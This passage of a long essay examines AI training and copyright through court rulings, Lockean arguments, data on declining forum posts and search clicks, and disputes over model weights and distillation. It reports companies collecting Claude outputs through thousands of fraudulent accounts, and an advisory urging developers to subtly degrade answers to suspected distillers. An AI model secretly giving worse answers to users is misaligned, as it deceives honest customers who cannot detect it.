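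A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a complaint by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had given users the lyrics of well-known German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos", almost word for word in reply to simple requests. The judges held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, even though the words existed only as probabilities spread across many parameters, because a user could retrieve them with a short question.

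According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the judges held that Germany's text-and-data-mining exception covered neither the memorisation nor the chatbot's outputs. They accepted that the exception covers copies made to analyse text, but thought that a model that keeps a whole lyric does more than extract information about it, and that such copies would harm songwriters' ability to earn money from their work. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible for the outputs, because the users had asked only simple questions and the model had supplied the words.

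TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the Munich Regional Court issued an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later. Such an injunction is hard to obey because a developer can't easily delete one song from a model's weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI may need output filters, licences, or retraining for later versions.

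The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the facts differed. GEMA showed that a short request produced nearly all of a song's lyrics, whereas the evidence in London was that the model stored none of the pictures. Neither ruling settles how a British judge should treat a model that can reproduce lyrics.

Legal scholars disagree about the principle. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* contrasts Cooper and Grimmelmann, who think a model has memorised a work if someone can get a near-exact copy out of it, with Larroyed, who doubts that memorisation should be a legal concept at all. Sceptics of the Munich ruling can object that a user may get a text out of a model by supplying much of it in the prompt, which proves little about what the model held. That is a good objection to tests that give a model half a chapter and ask for the rest, but it doesn't work well against GEMA's evidence, because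 someone who asks for the words of "Atemlos" has supplied only the title.

GEMA's argument helps writers whose texts are repeated on thousands of websites, such as hit songs and famous speeches, but probably not the volunteer whose answer appeared once. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that GEMA wants licence fees both for training and for what the models reproduce. GEMA's main aim is not to stop developers from using songs, so even owners with a right to refuse may use that right mostly to get paid.

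OpenAI appealed the Munich ruling in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice. In London that same month, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy. If the Munich ruling stands, a company that trained a model lawfully in Japan could still infringe copyright by offering it in Germany, at least for any songs the model can reproduce.

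## Whether copying leaves others worse off

Some of these rules depend on harm. American judges weigh what copying does to an author's market, and Japan's exception doesn't apply where copying would unreasonably harm the owner. Philosophers have used a similar test since the seventeenth century to judge whether people may take things from a common stock. Developers seem to pass it easily, because copying a text uses none of it up. However, copying may reduce the income, readers or goodwill that lead people to write new texts.

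### Enough, and as good

In the *Second Treatise*, Locke requires a taker to leave "enough, and as good" for others. He compares someone who does so to a man drinking from a river. Nobody can complain, however much the man drinks, because a whole river of the same water remains.

Developers can find more support in what Locke wrote about farming. He reckoned that ten enclosed acres provided as much as a hundred wild ones, so a farmer who enclosed ten in effect gave ninety to mankind. A company could likewise argue that a free chatbot gives the public more than the company took. But Locke treated English common land differently, because villagers shared it by agreement and under the law. Nobody could enclose part of it without the other commoners' consent, and what remained would not be as good for them as the whole had been. Wikipedia, which has editors and rules, is more like an English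 common than like the river.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, kept only a weak version of Locke's condition, under which nobody may permanently appropriate an unowned thing if this worsens the position of people who can no longer use it, unless he compensates them. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not, therefore, charge whatever he likes. Nozick did not count lost chances to appropriate things, or a shopkeeper's lost sales to a new competitor, as worsening someone's position in this sense. He also thought that a medical researcher who makes a drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms worsens nobody's position, since everyone else can still get the chemicals.

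Nozick's version suits developers best. A scraped article remains available to others, like the chemicals in his example, and a newspaper that loses readers to a chatbot is harmed only by competition. But Nozick was writing about things that nobody had owned before, so a developer that relies on him has to assume that the article was unowned, although copyright law treats it as owned.

In *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, the American legal scholar Wendy Gordon (1993) applied Locke's duty not to harm others to works that have an author. A composer who lives on her royalties can suffer as much from a bootlegger as from a thief who steals her food, even though she still has the score. Gordon condemned such harm only when it was unjustified. Her example is a stranger in a wood full of ripe apples who takes some from another person's pile just to save himself the trouble of picking.

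Gordon argued from Locke's condition that an author may not forbid a use if the ban would leave someone worse off than if the work had never existed. Once a mathematician's colleagues have all adopted Arabic numerals, for example, she can't do useful work in Roman ones, so the inventor of Arabic numerals may not forbid her to use them. Gordon applied the test to each person separately, so a gain for society as a whole does not cancel one person's loss. She accepted that money can make up for lost money, but thought that little could make up for lost freedom of expression.

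A developer that can't copy one newspaper article is no worse off than if the reporter had never written it, so this test gives it no right to the article. It would have a better claim if owners withheld nearly all recent writing, because a model that knew nothing of the modern world would be handicapped. Copyright already reduces this handicap by leaving facts and ideas free for anyone to use.

Where a ban would go too far, Gordon suggested that the author might still receive payment, capped at what the user earned from the work. She thought this would probably suit only commercial users, and admitted that courts would find it hard to work out how much of a user's income came from any one source.

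### Worse off than what

To say that someone is worse off, one has to say compared with what. Natural Rights Libertarian, a blog, quotes Nozick raising this problem himself, and Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) objects that he never solved it. He can't have meant the present state of affairs, since he did not claim that the changes he wanted would benefit everyone alive. A more recent philosophical work, *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, fixes the comparison by imagining the closest possible world in which the taker had not appropriated the thing. For AI training, people could choose at least three comparisons:

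- the web as it was before developers scraped it
- a world that developed normally but without the models
- a world with similar models, trained only on text that was free to use or whose owners had agreed

Locke's condition concerns what remains in the common stock, so the natural comparison is with the web before scraping. This comparison is easy to make, but using it means blaming developers for changes that were already under way. Nozick's condition requires a comparison with a world without the models, where newspapers keep the readers they lost to chatbots but nobody has a chatbot. Gordon's complaint is about copying a particular author's work, so it requires a comparison with a world where the chatbot exists but was not trained on that work.

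The choice of baseline matters most for licence fees. A newspaper that receives no fee has lost one only in comparison with a world in which developers had to ask permission. Without models, there would be no training licences to sell.

### The questions people stopped asking

Researchers have studied the effect of chatbots most closely on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free. AI developers have long trained models on its archive, which contributors release under licences that allow reuse with credit.

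del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four similar sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Two of those sites served programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to the other sites, and the average fall over the six months was 15 percent. New and expert users both posted less. The votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT wasn't just replacing poor questions.

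This is also the best evidence that a model can do harm with what it learned in training. For nearly all of those six months, ChatGPT could not open web pages, so it answered programmers' questions from its weights. But copying Stack Overflow may not have caused the loss, because a model trained only on software manuals and openly licensed code might have answered many of the same questions.

Stack Overflow was also shrinking before ChatGPT, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) argues that researchers can mistake such trends for an effect of AI. It compares 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby communities over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the information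 communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error excluded any fall larger than 3.4 percent.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared on each of 66 earlier dates, and found "effects" as large as those in published studies. Posts to communities such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions out of curiosity, fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years. Machine-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones, so the researchers also ran software that detects AI text. By its estimate, the share of such posts rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones.

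The earlier decline in questions on Stack Overflow can't explain how sharply they have fallen since 2022. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), a trade-press analysis of the site's own database, reports that users asked 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. If the number had kept falling at its 2016–2022 rate of about 8 percent a year, they would have asked about a million in 2025. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. The database omits deleted questions and doesn't show how many people still read the old answers.

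Chatbots are probably not the only cause. Programmers had long complained about hostile moderators, and in one sample of 968 posts by newcomers, about half were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Ethereum Stack Exchange, a sister site for blockchain developers, received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) also reports that the site's top-rated users wrote 54 percent of accepted answers in 2020 and only 11 percent in 2022. Many of these experts had therefore stopped answering before ChatGPT could have driven them away.

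Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which kinds of questions people stopped asking on Stack Overflow, using more than two million questions posted between 2020 and 2025. The share of easy questions fell most, almost entirely on topics that already had many posts. This would be expected if models had learned the answers from those posts. But popular topics also have the most manuals, tutorials and beginners, so the pattern doesn't show that the posts themselves caused the decline.

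Han and colleagues conclude that more complex knowledge persists, because the share of questions about the programming language Python that were advanced rose from 15 to 54 percent. But the number of advanced questions probably fell. The whole site received 3,314 questions in December 2025, about 3 percent of its monthly average in 2022. If Python questions fell by a similar proportion, programmers were asking only about a tenth as many advanced ones as before.

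### Readers who no longer click

Websites may also lose readers to search summaries. Google's AI Overviews are machine-written answers that appear above the ordinary results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a result in 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary and 8 percent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with one. These figures don't prove that the summaries reduced clicks, because Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions that people would have settled without clicking.

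Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran an experiment that avoids this problem and summarised it in ProMarket. In early 2026, they recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension, which hid Google's AI summaries from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. When a summary appeared, it cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8 percent and increased the number of searches that ended without any click by 34.5 percent. According to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*, clicks on adverts did not fall, and users did not find searching any better with the summaries. All the participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the effect on phones may differ.

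Wikipedia gets 70 to 80 percent of its visits from search engines, according to industry reports cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). The study compared English articles with the same articles in languages for which Google had not yet introduced AI summaries, and estimated that the summaries cut visits to the English articles by about 15 percent. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's total human traffic fell by 8 percent over a year. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but it finds its editors and donors among its readers.

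Some sites have gained. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an estimate that AI Overviews increased comments in Reddit communities by 12 percent, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit.

Chatbots send websites fewer readers than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found, using browsing records from American desktop computers, that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. A session can include several questions, so the gap per question is probably larger. People also made fewer ordinary searches after they started using ChatGPT. Sites that depend on advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

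Google argues that the remaining clicks are worth more, because people who click after reading a summary are more interested. Publishers' accounts suggest that the higher value doesn't make up for the lost clicks. According to PPC Land, the advertising company Index Exchange found that advertising opportunities fell at 69 percent of the publishers on its platform in 2025. The German publisher Bauer cited lost clicks as one of three reasons for closing a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from the effects of other pressures on publishers.

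Most of the damage in these studies comes from live retrieval, not training. To produce a search summary, Google's software fetches relevant pages and a model condenses them. It could do this with a newspaper's article even if Google had never trained a model on that newspaper. The model had to learn to write from somebody's text, but it would write much the same summary if any one newspaper had been left out of its training. A ban on training would therefore not restore most of the lost clicks, and publishers can't use the click figures to show that training harmed them.

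Crawling can also harm a site directly. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that crawlers accounted for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*). The bandwidth it used for downloads of images and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. At times of heavy traffic, the foundation had trouble serving human readers.

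The comparison with Locke's river fails here because server capacity is limited. The strain crawlers put on servers is a real harm under any of the three comparisons, and the easiest to repair, since developers could pay for the capacity they use or share one copy instead of each fetching their own. The figures don't separate crawlers that collect training text from those that fetch pages for chatbots.

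### Books in another author's style

A model can also harm writers by producing works that compete with theirs. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested how well models can do this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They had graduates of creative-writing programmes and three leading chatbots write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them trained writers, compared the passages without knowing which ones people had written.

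When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on individual authors' complete works. After that, the trained readers preferred the machine's passages, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and a smaller one for quality. Fine-tuning the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers estimated was 99.7 percent less than a professional writer would earn for the work.

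This study comes closer than any of the others to measuring the effect of copying particular books, because the same chatbot did much worse without the extra training. But since the result depended largely on that training, it is weak evidence about ordinary scraping, in which one novel is a tiny part of trillions of tokens. Readers also judged short passages without buying anything, and someone who loves a novelist may not want a passage she knows is an imitation.

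Whether such competition would wrong the novelist depends on the theory. Nozick would not count it as a wrong, and American judges disagree about whether it weakens a fair use defence. The novelist has a better case on Gordon's theory. A company that fine-tunes a model on her complete works to sell imitations, because this is cheaper than paying a writer, looks like the stranger taking apples from somebody else's pile.

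### What a text sells for

Licensing deals give a rough idea of the income that authors lose when developers copy without paying. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter and $549 million from advertising. In 2024 Reddit told investors that it held more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments. At that quarterly rate, a year of licensing income would come to less than a cent per item. A volunteer who had written 400 answers would receive about $3.40 a year if Reddit passed on everything it earned from them.

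Rights to train on books sell for far more. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors half of a $5,000 fee for letting a technology company train on a book for three years. That is well above the $150 that Kandpal and Raffel calculated as the cost of writing a novel at a low hourly wage, and of the same order as the $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated copies.

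The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. The deal covers both AI training and the use of *Times* summaries and excerpts in Amazon's products, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is for training. The whole sum is at most about 1 percent of the newspaper's 2024 revenue. A newspaper that depends on search could lose much more from a 40 percent fall in clicks than from never selling a licence.

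None of these prices measures the value of the text very well. Both sides negotiate while judges are still deciding whether developers need a licence, which lowers what a developer will pay, while the threat of a lawsuit raises it. Keller's point about scale also applies, since developers pay little for any one text they can do without, however much they need the whole collection.

### Pages that close

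Copying removes nothing from a website, but it leaves less for others if owners respond by shutting people out. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined 14,000 websites whose text appears in widely used open corpora. Within about a year, owners had used robots.txt to forbid AI crawlers from collecting at least 5 percent of the text in C4, one of those corpora. Among the best-maintained sources in C4, the share was at least 28 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

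These figures show what owners asked for, not what crawlers did. A robots.txt file has no effect on a person with a browser, so readers don't lose access, but people who copy pages for other purposes can. Noroozian and colleagues point out that a file listing crawlers by name can't easily distinguish their purposes, so researchers, web archives and museums may lose access along with AI companies.

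*Response to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Consultation* (Westenberger, 2026) cites an April 2026 report that publishers were blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages. The publishers feared that AI companies would train on the archived copies. Historians in 2050 may therefore find no record of news pages that anyone could read in 2026.

Closure also favours companies that copied early. They keep the text they collected before owners objected, while a university that starts now can collect less. Locke's condition applies quite literally here, because the first takers have not left as good for those who come later. Nozick's version excludes this loss, since he did not count a reduced chance to appropriate things as making someone worse off.

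Owners closed their pages in response to scraping, and that response was easy to foresee. This weakens the defence developers could offer, that the owners chose to close the pages and had every right to. Developers that ignore robots.txt bear more of the blame, because an owner whose requests are ignored has good reason to block every bot or put the page behind a login.

### Who writes the next text

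People have also gained a great deal from the models. Programmers who asked questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange in 2025 waited a median of nearly 13 hours for a first answer, while a chatbot replies in seconds. About half of professional developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI tools daily, according to PPC Land. The forum volunteer probably benefits too, since she has her own questions about tax or medicine. Nozick allowed appropriators to compensate people they would otherwise leave worse off, and free use of a good chatbot might fully compensate someone who earned nothing from her answers.

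A programmer's gain doesn't compensate a reporter who loses her job. Gordon's method considers each person separately, so it would not let the company offset one against the other. Nor did Gordon think that the public has a right to cheap access to a work, so on her theory the benefit to readers would not by itself justify harming an author. A utilitarian would disagree and weigh the total gains against the total losses, but nobody has reliable figures for either.

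The programmer's gain also leaves other programmers worse off. The answers she got on a public forum stayed there for everyone, but her exchanges with a chatbot are private. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that the company can learn from such conversations while its competitors and the public cannot, so a public archive gradually becomes a private one.

They also warned that AI developers would run short of human writing to train on. This warning looks weaker for programming than it did in 2024, because models have kept getting better at programming even though most people have stopped posting on Stack Overflow. A model can test code by running it, and can read the manual for a new tool.

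The argument that copying destroys the source of future text is strongest for news and other first-hand reporting. A model's weights do not contain what a town council decided last night, so a newspaper has to pay a reporter to attend the meeting. But newspapers lose readers mostly to search summaries and chatbots that fetch current pages, and training on a five-year-old article probably does them little harm. Training did the clearest damage to programming forums, which now seem to be the least necessary source of text for models.

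The evidence is thin for the many kinds of writing that fall between these two cases. Nobody knows how many bloggers have stopped writing because they resent the scraping rather than because fewer people visit. These studies counted posts and clicks and did not ask people why they stopped.

When the evidence doesn't settle whether copying causes harm, the decision depends on who has to prove it. In *A Natural Right to Copy*, Lunney (2019) replied to Gordon that people who want to forbid copying should have to justify the ban, and that copiers shouldn't have to justify copying. He argued that children learn to walk and talk by imitation, and that no society had copyright before the printing press. He also imagined one world of brilliant people who can't copy and another of good copyists with no creativity. The copyists would eventually progress, because accidents would produce new ideas and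 copying would preserve them, while the brilliant people would have to keep reinventing the same things.

Lunney's default is persuasive for an old forum answer, because nobody can point to much harm from training on it. It is less persuasive for a search summary of this morning's news, because an experiment has measured the loss of clicks. His argument also rests on what people need in order to learn and flourish, so a company can use it only to the extent that people, and not just the company, benefit from the copying.

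## What the developer owns after training

A developer could have the right to copy the pages it trained on but no right to stop others from copying what it makes from them. Judges have long distinguished taking a thing from owning it afterwards, most famously in Pierson v. Post (1805). Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on unowned land on Long Island when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the animal and carried it off. New York's Supreme Court decided for Pierson. The majority held that a hunter owns a wild animal only once he has killed it, mortally wounded it or trapped it so that it can't escape. Judge Brockholst Livingston dissented because he thought nobody would get up at dawn to chase foxes if a "saucy intruder" could take the catch.

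This is the rule of capture. Under a related rule, a wild animal that escapes and regains its freedom belongs to nobody again. These rules can't justify taking most web text, which already has an owner, but they describe quite well what developers hold after training. Developers firmly control the weights while these stay on their own servers, but have very little control over text their models have already sent out. When they complain that rivals profit from their investment, they are making Livingston's losing argument.

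### How developers hold their weights

Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models secret. Customers send requests to the company's computers, which run the model and return only the answer. Trade secret law supports this arrangement. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an early analysis, concluded that a model might qualify as a trade secret if its owner took reasonable precautions against disclosure. An engineer who sold the weights to a rival would therefore be in serious legal trouble. But American trade secret law generally lets people buy a product and figure out how it works, and it is unclear how far a company can prevent this by contract.

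Developers keep their training data secret too. One objection, from an essay in Bot Populi's series on AI and culture, is that this secrecy stops researchers from auditing the data or building alternative models, even though much of the data began as public knowledge.

Copyright probably adds little protection for a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives two reasons, both based on American law. First, copyright requires a human author, but the training program, rather than a person, sets the billions of numbers in a model. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

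The best counterargument is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which people can't easily read any more than they can read weights. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates a program that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody at the company wrote the weights. Developers face a different risk from the training text, which other people wrote. If weights are a compressed version of that text, a possibility that *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) considers, the copyrights in the text may extend to the weights.

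A developer could claim that its model contains works it owns, such as examples its staff wrote. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company will, because authors use the same argument against developers.

A developer has little control over a model once its weights are circulating. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests over unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests.

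The claim to outputs is weaker still. The U.S. Copyright Office would not register a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style if a user asked a model for it, because the model determines the rhymes, lines and words. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that an American copyright needs a human author. A person who substantially reworks a model's text can own her own contribution, but an ordinary chatbot answer is probably in the public domain, even though nearly everything the chatbot learned from is under copyright.

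### What customers promise

Developers therefore rely on contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) assign the user all the company's "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output, but forbid using it to develop competing models. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer likewise owns the outputs but may not use the service to train competing models or help anyone else do so. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* explains that a customer may use outputs to train a tool that sorts reviews or summarises documents, but not a general chatbot.

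This is an odd sort of ownership. Someone who buys a cookbook may open a restaurant across the road from its author.

The treatment of customers' own text is odder. Anthropic promises its business customers not to train on their content, but OpenAI may train on ordinary ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out. A rival, by contrast, needs permission before it can train on the output of OpenAI's models.

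The bans affect small projects that try to follow the rules. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a project to build a model for Tamil speakers, used Claude, GPT and Gemini to plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations. It used only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to write the replies that the model learned from.

It is unclear whether courts would enforce these terms. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over them, although several had suspended accounts. Some American judges won't enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows, and a ban on competing may violate antitrust law.

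Anthropic has conflicting interests in how this uncertainty is resolved. It argued that Reddit's claims against it, including breach of the user agreement, were really copyright claims, which would help get them dismissed. If a judge accepted that argument, Anthropic's own customers would have a similar defence against claims that they breached its terms. If Reddit wins its contract claim, Anthropic's terms will look stronger, but its scraping will look more expensive.

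### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the answers of a stronger one, the "teacher", so that it responds similarly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages for further training of Alibaba's Qwen. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

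In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for some 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread their requests over thousands of accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

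In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused. They called distillation a legitimate technique but said that these companies had used it at "industrial scale", made it the core of their development and broken American companies' terms of use. They advised American developers to detect suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it.

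Some details of the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. Neither point refutes the allegation that the companies used false accounts.

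China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The state-run Global Times reported the reply and added that the agencies had published no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials were a little softer in private. According to AsiaOne, they told American counterparts in July that distillation was standard but that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitment. According to one American official, Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

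### Whether the two cases differ

Critics of Anthropic's complaint pointed out that the company had trained on other people's writing without asking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had recently agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and was fighting a separate case over Reddit posts. He added that American developers defend their own data collection as fair use while demanding action against foreign companies that copy from them.

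Developers can answer that a web page is open to anyone, whereas Claude writes an answer only when a customer asks, on Anthropic's computers, after the customer has accepted the terms. Anthropic adds that customers who train a rival model on Claude's outputs use Anthropic's infrastructure and investment against it, and that the rival model won't have Anthropic's safeguards.

Investment doesn't distinguish the developer's claim from the authors' claims, because authors invested too. By Kandpal and Raffel's method, the estimated cost of writing the text in the Olmo 3 training mix is about $9.5 billion.

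A distiller with an account has made a promise that a stranger reading a forum answer usually hasn't, and that does separate them, at least in law. Many websites have also posted terms against scraping, but developers have argued, often correctly as a matter of law, that a notice on a page doesn't bind a crawler. Developers can get binding promises from their own customers because they can require an account from anyone who wants answers in bulk. A volunteer who wants strangers to find her answer can't put it behind a login, so the legal difference here comes largely from who can demand an agreement.

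Competition is the developers' better argument. A distiller wants to sell the same service to the same customers, much as INS sold AP's news and Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. A plumber who answers questions online doesn't compete with a chatbot in that way. Her answer is also a tiny part of the training data, while the teacher model's answers may supply much of what the student model learns about a skill. But some publishers do compete with chatbots, and a newspaper whose readers now ask a chatbot for the news can make the same complaint as Anthropic.

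Lying to gain access is wrong whoever owns the outputs. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that this did not excuse Anthropic's pirated library. Anthropic can therefore consistently object to fraudulent accounts while defending training on text it obtained lawfully, provided it accepts the same rule for its own pirated copies. But this argument does not justify stopping honest customers from training chatbots on the outputs. A university that paid for every answer under its own name and trained an open chatbot on them would have deceived nobody, yet Anthropic's terms would still forbid it.

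The security argument is serious, since a distilled model could help with hacking or weapons. But it concerns who should have dangerous abilities, and the same danger would arise if a company built such a model without distillation. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators forbid harmful uses than let companies do it through terms that also forbid competition. Anthropic's ban partly matches the danger, because it allows customers to train a program that sorts reviews, which can't help anyone build a weapon. But it also forbids training a small Tamil chatbot, which a rule aimed only at danger would allow.

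A clear test of what the developer owns is a chatbot's answer that a customer has posted on a public forum. A rival that scrapes the answer from the forum hasn't agreed to the developer's terms, deceived the developer or used its computers. If the developer may train on an answer that a volunteer wrote on the forum, the rival may train on the chatbot's answer too. The rival has the stronger legal case, because the volunteer's words are under copyright and the chatbot's probably aren't. A developer that objected would be claiming more rights over its model's text than it grants the volunteer over hers.

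Developers have a claim against people who deceive them, and a weaker contract claim against customers who break a promise. They have no general right to stop others from learning from their models' output.

### Capture, share-alike or a royalty

Under the rule of capture, a developer owns its model for as long as it can keep others away from the weights, and it owes nobody anything. The rule is easy to apply and rewards building models, but it also rewards secrecy and gives nothing to people who had a claim before the capture. A developer that relies on the rule should also accept that it loses its claim to the model if the weights leak, just as a hunter loses the claim to a wild animal that escapes.

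A share-alike rule, like the one in Wikipedia's licence, would instead require anyone who builds on a commons to leave the result open. The condition in Wikipedia's licence has force because copying without a licence would normally infringe copyright, so a developer who wants to escape it needs a gap in copyright. There are several:

- If training is fair use, or falls under a statutory exception, the developer doesn't need the licence and the condition never applies. Creative Commons, which wrote the licence, says so in its text.
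- The model must count as an adaptation of the articles. The builders of *Agaram 2.5B* take the position that a model is not a copy or adaptation of the dataset it learned from, but acknowledge that the law is unsettled.
- The licence defines an adaptation as something that is itself under copyright. If weights have no copyright, as Henderson and Lemley believe, they may fall outside the definition altogether.

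The condition would have a better chance against a model that can reproduce whole articles, for the reasons the Munich judges gave about song lyrics.

Some licensors have tried to close these gaps. *Agaram 2.5B* used text that an Indian program had extracted from scanned pages, and the program's licence treats any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. Nobody has shown that such a clause binds anyone. Henderson and Lemley also point out that open licences depend on copyright, so a developer that published uncopyrightable weights under a share-alike licence might be unable to stop another company from keeping its improvements secret.

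Share-alike conditions can also conflict. Agaram's builders found that a Tamil version of Alpaca, a set of practice conversations made with an OpenAI model, carried a licence that allows commercial use, while the original Alpaca data allows only non-commercial use. And if one share-alike source could require a whole model to be open, Wikipedia and Wikibooks would set the terms for the rest of the Olmo 3 mix, though they make up only 0.04 percent of it. A legislature could avoid these problems by requiring publication directly. It could let developers keep their weights secret for a few years and then make them publish, much as inventors must publish their methods in return for a patent.

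Under a royalty, the developer would pay for its use of everyone's text and keep its model private, so no one would have to publish a dangerous system. Seabed law works this way on paper, since a miner owns the ore it brings up and owes a payment on it. A royalty suits models better than capture or share-alike in one respect. A model's value comes partly from the text and partly from the engineering, and a royalty can divide that value while leaving the model with the developer. Paying would also strengthen the developer's case against distillers, because critics could no longer accuse it of taking text for free while refusing to give its model away.

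### Open weights as repayment

Some developers already publish their weights, which anyone can then download, run and adapt. This looks like a fair return for text that was open to them, and in one way a better one than a free chatbot, because the company can't take the weights back. Developers in other countries benefit too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on top of Chinese open models. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a public supercomputer, shows that a model can be open from the start.

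By this measure, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish many of their models, have returned more to the public than a company that only sells access. This weakens the claim that they simply stole from people who had earned what they held, though it doesn't excuse using false accounts.

How much a release gives back to the public depends on its terms. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve rival language models. Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 but required developers who build on it to begin their model's name with "Llama". Garrido-Merchán lists "openwashing" among the main threats to shared AI resources. The term means calling a system open while withholding what would make it open. Someone who has the weights but not the training data can use the model, but can't rebuild it or see whose writing went into it. The Allen Institute also publishes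 its training data, so authors can at least check whether their writing is in it.

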